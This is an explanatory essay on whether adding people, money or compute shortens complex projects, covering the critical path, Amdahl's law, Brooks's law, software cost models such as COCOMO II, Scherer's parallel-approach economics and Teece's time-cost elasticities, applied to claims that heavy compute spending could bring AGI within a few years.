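# Does adding money, people or compute make complex engineering projects finish sooner?

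## What would it mean for extra resources to shorten a project?

Schedule compression means finishing a project earlier than its normal plan allows, usually by adding people, money or equipment. In the late 1950s, Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method, which is still a standard way to work out which tasks determine a project's finish date. Software engineers and economists have since tried to measure how much time schedule compression saves and how much it costs. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), because some people think a large enough increase in spending on computers might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI means, roughly, AI at or above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks.

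People who say that more resources speed up a project may mean that the resources save some time, that they save time in proportion to their amount, or that they would save time even when nobody yet knows how to reach the goal. Each claim needs different evidence. Doubling the workforce can save a few months without halving the schedule, and money that greatly speeds up a project once a design exists may do very little before then.

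### Effort and duration

Effort is the amount of work a project takes. Managers measure it in person-months, dollars or, for computing, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Duration is the calendar time from start to finish. In the simplest case, duration is effort divided by the number of workers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, publishes a guide to project schedules. GAO's *Resources, Effort, and Duration* gives the textbook example of a 16-hour task, which takes one full-time employee two days and two employees one day.

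According to the same guidance, doubling the staff does not necessarily halve the time. Complex tasks can even take longer with more people, because they have to communicate and coordinate. Other tasks have a fixed duration. A satellite needs the same number of days in a vacuum chamber however many engineers monitor the test, so extra engineers add effort and cost without changing the finish date.

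COCOMO II, a cost model that researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) calibrated on 161 software projects, estimates how much extra effort it takes to shorten a whole project. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) estimates that an average program of 100,000 lines of code takes about 587 person-months of effort and 29.7 months of calendar time, with a staff of about 20. That duration is the nominal schedule, which assumes the project is staffed at its most efficient level. Finishing in 75 percent of that time, or about 22 months, takes 1.43 times the effort. The total rises to about 839 person-months, and the staff nearly doubles to roughly 38 people.

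A project's minimum schedule is the shortest duration it can reach, however many resources are added. COCOMO II's table of multipliers ends at 75 percent of the nominal schedule, and the software engineer Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), treats that point as the minimum. He relies on a 2006 book by Steve McConnell that compared published studies and cost models. According to Meyer, they disagree about how much it costs to go faster, but none allows a reduction of more than 25 percent. Meyer calls this limit a theorem, though he admits that it is an empirical result and not a logical one. It describes software teams and doesn't establish the limit for a reactor or an AI model.

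### The critical path

Such a floor exists largely because of the order of the work. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through a project's sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest possible completion date. Tasks off the path have float, which is the amount of time they can slip without delaying the finish. Spending on those tasks may be useful for other reasons, but only shortening the critical path brings the end date forward, as GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* points out.

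Suppose a project needs 6 months of design, 12 months of building and 6 months of testing. Each stage must finish before the next can start, so the project takes 24 months. Suppose also that only the building can be divided among more workers. With twice the builders, that stage takes 6 months and the whole project takes 18. With unlimited builders, that stage takes no time, but the project still takes 12 months because design and testing take 6 months each.

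Suppose the tests also need a special rig, which the manager orders on the first day and the supplier delivers 15 months later. Under the original plan, building ends in month 18, so the rig has three months of float. With twice as many builders, building ends in month 12, but the finished product then waits three months for the rig. The project takes 21 months instead of the expected 18, so half of the expected saving is lost. The critical path now runs through the rig's delivery, and to recover those three months the manager has to pay the supplier to deliver sooner, because adding more builders wouldn't help.

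Managers can also change the order of the work. GAO distinguishes crashing, which means adding resources to a task, from fast tracking, which means overlapping tasks that would ideally run in sequence. Without the rig, if the designers release half of their drawings after three months, an ordinary crew can start building in month 3, and the project ends in month 21 with no extra builders. The risk is that the second half of the design contradicts the first and the crew has to tear out what it has built. A long task may also turn out to be several shorter ones that different teams can do at the same time, and GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* recommends looking for such splits, especially on the critical path. Some work therefore runs in sequence only because of how the plan was drawn up.

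### Amdahl's law

The serial fraction, s, is the share of a project's time that cannot be divided among more workers or machines. In the example (without the rig) it is 12 months out of 24, or 0.5. If N is the factor by which the workers on the divisible part increase, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.5 and N = 2, the speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33, which shortens the project from 24 months to 18. As N grows without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. Here 1/s is 2, which gives the same 12-month minimum as before.

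| Builders, relative to the original crew | Building (months) | Whole project (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 12 | 2.00 |

The formula is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, though his original paper has no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against computers made of many processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions machines executed went on data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential by nature. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit any parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

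Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics programs run on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Their serial fractions were between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. The results differ because Amdahl's formula holds the problem fixed, while the Sandia team let the problem grow with the machine, as scientists normally do when they get a better computer. The divisible part of the work expanded and the serial part stayed about the same size, so the serial share became negligible. Gustafson's speedup compares the parallel run with the time a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. The users got a far bigger calculation in the same time.

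The difference matters for AI. A laboratory with twice as many chips can try to train the same model sooner, which is Amdahl's case, or spend the same number of weeks on a larger training run, which is Gustafson's. If AGI needs only a larger training run of a known kind, extra chips could help a laboratory reach it sooner even if no single stage goes faster.

If anything, Amdahl's formula overestimates the speedup for a project with a fixed goal, because it leaves out the time spent on coordination. In the COCOMO II example, 1.9 times the staff gives a speedup of 1.33, which is what the formula would predict if about 47% of the work had to be done in sequence. Probably only part of that 47% is sequential work and the rest reflects time lost to coordination, but we can't tell from these two figures how much is due to each.

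### Late additions and first attempts

So far we have assumed that the extra workers are there from the beginning of the stage they work on. Suppose instead that the manager of the 24-month project doubles the crew nine months into building. Three months of building remain, so the new workers can save at most six weeks, even without counting the time needed to train them. Software engineers have a more pessimistic saying, Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later. Meyer dismisses the saying as a description of bad management, but he also notes that it covered only projects already behind schedule. It doesn't apply to a team that was large from the start.

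Planning a faster project from the start also differs from trying to speed up one that is already late. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering's manual, accelerated projects tend to need more effort in their early phases, to remove risks and refine the architecture, and more again later, when testing and documentation run in parallel. A manager who decides to accelerate after the early phases can no longer add the extra effort there.

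A larger assumption is that somebody can list the tasks in advance. COCOMO II, for example, starts from an estimate of the program's size. A contractor building the same bridge for the fifth time knows every task and how long it took last time. On a first attempt, the design may fail its tests and have to be redone from the start, perhaps more than once, so nobody can know the nominal schedule or the serial fraction in advance.

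Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that if the United States had spent 4 or even 40 percent of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no working atomic bomb by 1935. The science was immature, and nobody could yet have split the problem into pieces such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses, as scientists could by 1942. Levin and Maas borrow the term "surface area" for the extent to which a problem divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. It is roughly the inverse of the serial fraction, except that research can change it. Their 1932 case is a thought experiment, so it supports the logic but doesn't measure how much a given advance in theory would help.

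### What would have happened otherwise

With twelve times the usual number of builders, the example project finishes in 13 months. An ordinary crew would need 24, so an outsider who credited the enormous budget for the speed would be right. A second project with the same design and testing stages, but only one month of building for an ordinary crew, would finish in just over 12 months on the same budget. That would look even more impressive to the outsider, but the money would have saved less than one month.

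The time saved by extra resources is the difference between how long a project took and how long it would have taken with ordinary resources. The second duration is counterfactual, so it has to be estimated. For software, a nominal schedule based on past projects can serve as the estimate, but there is no such sample for the first atomic bomb or the first Moon landing. Levin and Maas loosely describe a sprint as cutting a path of more than a decade to about three and a half years for the Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the bomb), or to at most eight years for the Apollo Moon program. The three and a half years are documented, but the figure of more than a decade is a judgment about what would have happened without the project.

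Selection also complicates comparisons between well-funded and poorly funded projects. If governments commit such sums mainly when the science looks ready, the best-funded projects would have gone fairly quickly even on modest budgets, and the comparison will overstate the effect of money. It is just as easy to underestimate that effect, because a well-funded project that ran late might have run later still without the money. And if no government funded a goal at the level its planners asked for, there is no direct evidence of what full funding would have done.

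### Compute, AGI and the claim under test

Training compute measures effort as the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Whether 20,000 chips could do the same training in 45 days depends, as with the builders, on how well the work can be divided among them.

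AGI has no agreed definition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and note that people often use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. Levin and Maas mean broad, flexible systems that at least match humans in every cognitive domain, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that existing systems already are AGI against five families of definitions. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact count deserves little weight, but a forecast of AGI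 "within a few years" could clearly come true under one definition and fail under another.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Burnell and colleagues observe that modern systems can act on their environment and may call on other AI systems. An agent may therefore count as an extra worker, and a project can pay to add thousands of them.

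The claim being tested is that a large increase in spending on compute would bring AGI within a few years. Levin and Maas set out the reasoning in 2020 as one possibility among several. On this view, the theoretical breakthroughs have already happened, and a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, only needs orders of magnitude more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and compute. In terms of the example project, the design is finished and only the building remains, which can be split up. Levin and Maas thought it more likely at the time that basic research was still missing. They also allowed that one late theoretical discovery could make AGI possible on existing machines, in which case a giant budget would never help much.

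The claim rests partly on an analogy with past projects. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of US national income, which Levin and Maas scale to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. They add the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, note that large-scale engineering brought all five to completion, and see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. But a list of successes doesn't show how often the same approach fails. In a footnote, Levin and Maas do mention a failure, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. They say it was pursuing what would now be called AGI, and they think DARPA wrongly believed the problem was ready for engineering.

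## Does adding people make a software project finish sooner?

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argued that the person-month, the usual unit for scheduling such work, misleads managers. A project's cost is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but its progress usually isn't. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without needing to communicate, as they can when picking cotton.

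### Brooks's argument

A programmer who joins a project has to learn its technology, goals and plan. The team can't divide this training up, so the effort it takes grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The effort spent on communication can grow faster. If everyone's work has to fit with everyone else's, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, so doubling a team from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Brooks thought that on a software project the extra communication soon takes more time than dividing the work saves.

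Much of the work also has to happen in order. Brooks set aside a third of a schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing, and he considered debugging sequential by nature. With those proportions, adding programmers only to the coding stage can save at most a sixth of the schedule, by Amdahl's law.

The count of pairs is a worst case, and Brooks looked for a way to reduce the communication a large project needs. He knew that a very small team would be too slow for a large system. Ten excellent programmers would have needed about ten years to write OS/360, even if each were seven times as productive as a mediocre one and the team gained another factor of seven from needing less communication. Brooks therefore favored Harlan Mills's proposal to build large systems with teams of about ten, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the code and the others support that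 person. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, but if they work in 20 such teams and only the chief programmers have to coordinate with each other, the number falls to 190.

Brooks's figures on programmers' output don't isolate the effect of communication. In an extract from his book printed in the magazine Datamation, Brooks (1974) cited Joel Aron of IBM, who studied nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where there were very few interactions among people and parts of the system, and about 1,500 where there were many. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, programmers wrote about 600 words of code a year on control programs and 2,200 on language translators. But programs with many interacting parts are also harder to write, and Brooks asked which was the cause and which was the effect in the Bell figures. Even programmers working alone took more than four times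 as long to write a program twice as big.

Brooks summed up his argument in Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later, but he introduced it with the words "oversimplifying outrageously". On the next page of his book he made a much broader claim, that managers can't get workable schedules by using more people and fewer months. This claim would apply even to a team that was large from the start.

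### How late is too late?

Suppose six engineers are writing a program and their manager adds four more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and one of the original six trains them full-time. After that, all ten work at the same rate.

Four months of work for the original team is 24 engineer-months. Five engineers do 10 of them during the two months of training, and ten engineers do the remaining 14 in 1.4 months, so the project finishes in 3.4 months. If the original team has only two months of work left, 2 of the 12 engineer-months remain when the training ends, and the project finishes in 2.2 months, slightly later than it would have without help.

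| Months left for the original six | Months left with four more engineers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 later |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 sooner |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 sooner |
| 12 | 8.2 | 3.8 sooner |

Whether the law holds therefore depends on how late the help arrives. In general, the break-even point is the length of the training period multiplied by (1 + a/m), where m is the number of newcomers and a is the number of engineers whose time the training takes up. Here that is 2 × (1 + 1/4), or 2.5 months.

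This calculation leaves out the extra communication. A team of six has 15 pairs of people, and a team of ten has 45. If the additional coordination reduced everyone's output by 10 percent, the break-even point would move from 2.5 months to about 2.7. With a reduction of 40 percent or more, adding the four newcomers would never make the project finish sooner, however early they joined.

A manager also can't always add people quickly. Brooks cited an estimate by V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30 percent a year, and that faster growth strains the informal structure through which people communicate. At that rate a team takes more than two and a half years to double. This is one experienced person's estimate, though, and OS/360 reached more than 1,000 people within about three years.

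Brooks's own example supports his law less than he suggested. Three people have four months to finish a 12 person-month job, and they reach the first monthly milestone at the end of month 2, a month late. If only that first part was harder than expected, 9 person-months of work remain, and the three would finish at the end of month 5. Suppose the manager instead adds two people, and one of the original three spends month 3 training them. The other two keep working, so 7 person-months remain at the end of that month, which five people can do in 1.4 months. The project would then take 4.4 months, which is longer than planned but shorter than the 5 months it would take without the new people.

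Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined. For that to be true, dividing the work again and testing for longer would have to add another 3 person-months, a quarter of the original estimate. He said that both add work but didn't say how much.

Brooks also considered what would happen if the whole estimate was too low by half. Then 18 person-months of work remain after month 2, and the manager adds six people. Brooks left this calculation to the reader, but he had no doubt that the project would finish later than if the original three had carried on alone, which would take them until the end of month 8. Even if all three stopped work for a month to train the newcomers, nine people could finish at the end of month 5. To finish later than month 8, the larger team would have to create more than 27 person-months of extra work, and the corrected estimate for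 the entire project is only 24. More plausibly, a job of this size wouldn't divide among nine people, and some of them would have nothing useful to do. The extra people would then waste money, but they wouldn't necessarily delay the project.

### Tests of Brooks's law

The software engineer Steve McConnell repeated Brooks's law many times before deciding it was wrong. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), he called the month of training in Brooks's example "absurdly conservative", because three people can't build enough in two months for a newcomer to need a month to learn it. His more important objection concerns estimates. He cited a survey in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120 percent, and observed that most projects seem 90 percent complete for the last half of their duration. Neimeier (1994), in *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model*, cites a similar claim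 from a book by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, that managers generally don't know a project's real progress until it is 80 percent complete.

A manager who thinks three weeks of work remain will therefore often have six months left. In the example with six engineers, adding four people would be pointless if three weeks remained, but would save about six weeks if six months remained. The project would still miss its target date by a wide margin, and people might blame the newcomers. McConnell describes a 12-month project that gains two people in month 11, moves its target to month 14 and finishes in month 16. The developers blame the late hires for the delay, but the month 14 target wasn't based on a sound estimate.

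This weakens the everyday evidence for Brooks's law, because people who have watched late projects get later don't know when those projects would have finished without the extra people. It also weakens the evidence for McConnell's view, because he didn't compare late projects that added staff with similar ones that didn't. He conceded that every project eventually reaches a point where adding people does harm, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how early that point comes.

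A simulation can run the same project with different staffing. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick built a detailed model of how software teams hire, train and make progress. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) used such a model to simulate the staffing of a real project. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid found that the rates at which people leave, join and become productive can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. This supports the idea that training time matters a lot, but it is weaker evidence than data from real projects would be, because the result depends on how much time the modeler assumes training and communication take.

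Abdel-Hamid also explained why records of finished projects are hard to interpret. Managers hire and reschedule in response to their estimates, so a different estimate would have produced a different project. Suppose a project took 380 days and an estimation tool gives 237. The usual procedure counts this as an error of about 38 percent, which assumes that the project would still have taken 380 days if its managers had planned for 237.

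With that caution, QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, has some evidence on large teams. It compared projects with large teams to the average in its own database. Large teams finished small projects in the average time or less, but beyond about 100,000 lines of code they took about as long as average. Their software had more defects. It also cost about 3 times the average for a program of 50,000 lines and almost 8 times for one of a million lines.

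These figures compare team sizes, not the effect of adding people late, so they don't test Brooks's law directly. They do count against his prediction that larger teams take longer, because the larger teams weren't notably slower overall. But if the figures show what extra staff does to an ordinary project, the result is nearly as bad for managers, since a large program would cost several times as much and finish no sooner. They may not show this, because managers don't assign large teams at random. QSM suspects that some of these projects were already in trouble, and a project that was heading for a long delay but finished in average time may have gained a lot from its extra people. In *The Laws of Software Staffing*, another QSM publication, Beckett (2013) argues that most late projects suffer from an unreasonable deadline, unclear requirements or poor control of changes, which more programmers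 wouldn't fix.

### What a shorter schedule costs

Schedule models deal with projects that managers plan from the start to finish quickly. Most of them estimate how much extra effort this takes for a program of fixed size. Lawrence Putnam's model, the basis of QSM's product SLIM, has one of the steepest increases. In it, program size is proportional to effort^(1/3) × duration^(4/3), so for a fixed size, effort varies as 1/t⁴, where t is the duration. Finishing 10 percent sooner takes 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, times the effort, and finishing 25 percent sooner takes about 3.2 times the effort. Average staff is effort divided by duration, so it varies as 1/t⁵, and doubling it would shorten the project by only 13 percent.

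The fourth power isn't a general law. Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross (2009), in *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models*, use an equation of the same form but let the exponent vary, with effort proportional to 1/tʳ. Two exponents they derived from actual data were 0.88 and 0.085. With the first, finishing 25 percent sooner takes 29 percent more effort. With the second, it takes only about 2.5 percent more, which would make people and months almost interchangeable. In a third case effort and duration rose together, so there was no trade-off between them. Gaffney and colleagues warn that such relationships are correlations. A project that finished quickly with little effort may have had a better team, and adding people to another project wouldn't reproduce its result.

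COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981, has a much smaller penalty for shortening the schedule than Putnam's model. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the multipliers for both editions. Finishing in 75 percent of the nominal schedule took 23 percent more effort in the first edition and takes 43 percent more in COCOMO II. For 85 percent of the nominal schedule, the penalty rose from 8 to 14 percent. In COCOMO II, saving the first 15 percent of the time takes 14 percent more effort, and saving the next 10 percentage points raises the total by a further 25 percent.

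Yang and colleagues, including Boehm, thought even the newer penalty was too small. They divided each project's actual effort by the effort COCOMO II would predict if schedule pressure added no work. Among projects whose managers reported the heaviest schedule compression, the median ratio was 1.94 in the 161-project dataset behind COCOMO II and 1.62 in a later dataset. The 1.94 is rough because only 12 of the 161 projects were in that group.

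| Source of the estimate | Effort to finish in 75% of the time | Average staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| COCOMO, first edition | 1.23 times | 1.6 times |
| Gaffney and colleagues, exponent 0.88 | 1.29 times | 1.7 times |
| COCOMO II | 1.43 times | 1.9 times |
| Yang and colleagues, later dataset | 1.62 times | 2.2 times |
| Yang and colleagues, original 161 projects | 1.94 times | 2.6 times |
| Putnam's model | 3.16 times | 4.2 times |

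All of these estimates contradict Brooks's broader claim, since in each of them a manager can shorten the schedule by adding people. The trade is never even, because cutting the schedule by a quarter always takes more than 1.33 times the staff. But the estimates differ so much that a manager who wants to make that cut can't tell from them whether to budget for a quarter more effort or for three times the original effort.

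COCOMO II also doesn't predict whether an accelerated project will succeed. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering's manual, the user chooses a percentage of the nominal schedule, and the formula multiplies the nominal duration by that percentage. The model then estimates what the faster project would cost, assuming it meets its date.

### Is 25 percent the most that a manager can save?

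Meyer thinks that a manager with the right people, tools and skills can cut a nominal schedule by at most 25 percent. Meyer bases this limit on a chart in McConnell's 2006 book, where none of the curves from published studies and cost models shows a larger cut.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence of a limit because some of them assume one. According to Yang and colleagues, the commercial model SEER-SEM treats any schedule shorter than its optimum as impossible, and SLIM also has an "impossible region". Yang and colleagues list extending COCOMO II's table to greater compression as future work, so they evidently didn't regard 25 percent compression as a physical limit.

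Gaffney and colleagues show how a modeler can derive a minimum schedule from data. One method treats the past project with the most effort for its duration as the limit. A more cautious method sets the limit one standard error above the average. Either way, the limit is based on projects that earlier managers tried and completed. If few of them had the money or the motive to go faster, the data can't show what would have happened if more of them had.

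The nominal schedule is also too uncertain for a precise test. Managers of 99 of the 161 COCOMO II projects reported working to a nominal schedule. Yet 19 of those projects took less than 77 percent of the model's nominal time, and 9 took more than 152 percent. Perhaps some of the 19 teams reached or passed the supposed limit without noticing. More likely, the model's nominal schedules are often wrong, since the errors go in both directions. Errors this large make it impossible to use these projects to distinguish a limit of 25 percent from one of 20 or 35 percent.

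The figure is still a useful rule for planning. A manager who promises to halve an efficient schedule by hiring more programmers has little precedent for it, and the models suggest that the cost rises steeply well before that point. But the rule applies only to a project that already has its nominal staff. Softstar Systems, which sells software based on COCOMO II, gives the example of a 42.3 person-month project with a nominal schedule of 12.1 months and an average staff of 3.5 people. COCOMO II assumes that stretching a project to 160 percent of its nominal schedule leaves the total effort unchanged, so about 2.2 people could do the same work in 19.4 months. Raising that smaller team to 3.5 people from the start would save more than seven months, or 38 percent of the schedule, for the same total effort.

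## What does it cost to finish a development or construction project sooner?

The software models measure cost in person-months, but developing a new product or building a factory also takes materials and equipment, and often more than one attempt. Economists who study such projects therefore measure cost in money. Most of them have assumed that each additional month cut from a schedule adds more cost than the one before, an effect they call time compression diseconomies.

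To save time, a manager can put more people on each task, overlap tasks that would normally follow one another, or pursue several approaches to the same problem at once. Adding people is expensive because they have to coordinate, on a building site much as in software. Overlapping tasks and parallel approaches are expensive because nobody knows in advance how the work will turn out. A manager who starts building before the design is final may have to redo the work when the design changes, and one who pays for six approaches may turn out to need only one.

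### Overlapping tasks

Suppose a plant takes 12 months to design and 12 months to build. If the builders start six months before the design is finished, the plant can open after 18 months instead of 24. But if the finished design doesn't match what they have built, they start again in month 12, and the company has saved no time and paid for six months of building it can't use.

The earlier builders start, the more of the design they have to guess. Suppose the chance of having to start over is 10 percent with a three-month head start, 40 percent with six months and 80 percent with nine.

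| Head start (months) | Chance of starting again | Average time saved (months) | Average building wasted (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 40% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 80% | 1.8 | 7.2 |

With these invented figures, a nine-month head start saves less time than a three-month one and wastes 24 times as much building work. The table also leaves out the time needed to tear out the old work. If that took three months, the average saving from the six-month head start would fall to 2.4 months, and the plant would be finished slightly later with the nine-month head start than with none. But a real crew would rarely have to redo everything.

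The chance of rework depends mainly on how well the designers understand the plant. A company building a copy of an existing plant knows roughly what the last drawings will contain, so it can overlap the stages at little risk. The risk is much higher on a first attempt. PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, lists redoing work from the later stages of engineering design among the main reasons oil and gas projects run late and over budget, and recommends getting more right in the early feasibility studies. However, the magazine is describing rework in general, and overlap is only one cause.

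### Trying several approaches at once

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that a project's cost can rise ever faster as its schedule is shortened because nobody knows which approach will succeed. Most earlier results depended on the assumption that each extra worker on a task contributes less than the one before, but Scherer's result does not. Scherer introduced this explanation with the examples of Thomas Edison, who is said to have tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament, and the engineers of the Polaris missile, who pursued several ways of steering its thrust and found more than one that worked.

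Suppose each approach takes a year and has a 30 percent chance of success, regardless of what happens to the others. A manager who tries one at a time will need 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, on average. If k approaches run at once, they all fail with probability 0.7ᵏ, so

average time = 1 / (1 − 0.7ᵏ) years

average cost = k / (1 − 0.7ᵏ) approach-years

where an approach-year is the cost of running one approach for one year.

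| Approaches at once | Average time (years) | Average cost (approach-years) | Extra approach-years per year saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | – |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 12.2 | 45 |

Running three approaches at once instead of one saves 1.8 years and costs 37 percent more. Going from three to six saves less than five months and costs another 49 percent. Going from six to twelve saves about six weeks and costs another 79 percent. The schedule can't be shorter than one year, because each approach takes that long.

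The last column shows when going faster is worthwhile. A manager should go from three approaches to six only if having the result a year sooner is worth more than 5.7 approach-years. Scherer likewise concluded, more generally, that a manager should run more approaches at once when the result will be more valuable in each year after it arrives. He was arguing against the view, which he said was common in military circles, that running everything at once is always best.

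The waste comes from unneeded successes. With six approaches at once, each with a 30 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, there is a 58 percent chance that two or more will succeed in the same year. When success is rare, duplicates are rare too, so parallel work wastes very little. If each approach has a 1 percent chance per year, trying them one at a time takes 100 years on average. Trying ten at once takes an average of 10.5 years and 105 approach-years of work, so the project goes almost ten times as fast for only 5 percent more work.

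Spending more money can speed up a project almost in proportion, even when nobody knows which approach will work, as long as someone can list enough different approaches to try. Edison could list filament materials, but in Levin and Maas's example of nuclear physics in 1932, nobody could have listed approaches to building an atomic bomb.

Scherer also considered a manager who has a fixed number of approaches and gives up if they all fail. With ten approaches and a 20 percent chance for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent, whether the manager runs them all at once or in turn. Running all ten at once takes one period and costs ten times as much as one approach. If the manager runs them in turn and stops at the first success, then on average it takes 4.5 periods and costs 4.5 times as much as one approach.

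Speed costs more if the manager also wants to be nearly certain of success. In Scherer's calculations, a manager who wants a 50 percent chance of success pays about 1.4 times as much to run every approach at once as to spread them over 25 periods. A manager who wants a 99 percent chance pays about 4.3 times as much, because near-certainty requires a long list of approaches, and a patient manager would never have to pay for most of them.

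If the deadline is several periods away, the cheapest plan is to start with a few approaches and run more in each later period, because an early success avoids the cost of the larger groups. For 60 approaches with a 5 percent chance of success each, the cheapest plan over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. This cost only 3.3 percent less than running ten in every period.

### When the approaches aren't independent

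In the calculations so far, each approach has the same chance of success whether the manager runs it first or last. But researchers usually learn something from a failure, and this can only help approaches that start afterwards, so a manager who runs every approach in the first year doesn't benefit. Scherer concluded that learning makes working in sequence cheaper and somewhat faster.

Teams that work in parallel can also exchange ideas, share special equipment and compete with each other. Scherer thought these benefits might make a few parallel approaches cheaper than trying them one at a time, but he doubted that they would outweigh the waste as the number of approaches grew. Extra successes can also have some value, because the manager can choose the best one.

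Scherer's warning about large organizations is more relevant to crash programs. He wrote that when one organization runs all the approaches, those approaches tend to follow a fairly narrow line that its professional leaders favor. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat-sink designs for missiles re-entering the atmosphere.

Suppose every approach depends on the same untested idea, which has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each approach has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, none can work. Each approach still has a 30 percent chance overall. But the chance that at least one of three succeeds in the first year falls from 66 to 47 percent, and for six it falls from 88 to 50 percent. Going from three approaches to six now adds only three percentage points, and no number of approaches can raise the chance above 50 percent.

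So counting teams can badly overstate how much time funding them will save. If several AI laboratories all assume that a larger version of today's models will be enough for AGI, in that respect they are closer to pursuing one approach than several.

### The cost of getting close to the minimum schedule

The time-cost elasticity is the percentage by which a project's cost rises when its duration is cut by one percent. If doubling the workers halved the duration, the labor cost wouldn't change and the elasticity would be zero. A positive elasticity means that extra resources shorten the project less than in proportion. COCOMO II's estimate of the cost of finishing software in 75 percent of the nominal schedule corresponds to an average elasticity of about 1.2.

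The economist David Teece estimated elasticities for 20 projects in which companies set up manufacturing plants abroad using US technology. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used a cost function that has two limits:

C = V exp[φ / (t/α − 1)]

Here C is the cost of the project, t is its duration and α is the minimum schedule. As t falls toward α, the term in brackets grows without limit, and so does the cost. V is the lowest possible cost, which C approaches as t grows and the term in brackets shrinks to zero. The constant φ determines how quickly the cost rises as t falls. The elasticity at any duration is φ(t/α)/(t/α − 1)². The following figures are for φ = 0.5.

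| Duration | Cost | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 4α | 1.18V | 0.2 |
| 3α | 1.28V | 0.4 |
| 2α | 1.65V | 1.0 |
| 1.5α | 2.72V | 3.0 |
| 1.25α | 7.39V | 10.0 |

Cutting the duration by 25 percent raises the cost by 9 percent if the project goes from 4α to 3α, but by about 65 percent if it goes from 2α to 1.5α. An elasticity therefore means little unless we know how close the project already was to its minimum schedule. An estimate from projects at a normal pace would greatly understate the cost of a crash program.

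Like some of the software models, the formula takes a minimum schedule for granted. It also assumes that a longer schedule never costs more.

### What managers estimated

In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues studied the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations. They also examined how far the firms overlapped project stages and how this overlap was related to costs.

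Teece estimated that finishing sooner would have cost more. He found that each 1% cut in time would have raised costs by a larger percentage when the technology had never been used commercially, when the project was larger, and when the firm was larger. Most crash programs are large and aim at something new, so finishing them sooner would probably raise costs by a larger percentage than it would for the typical project in these studies.

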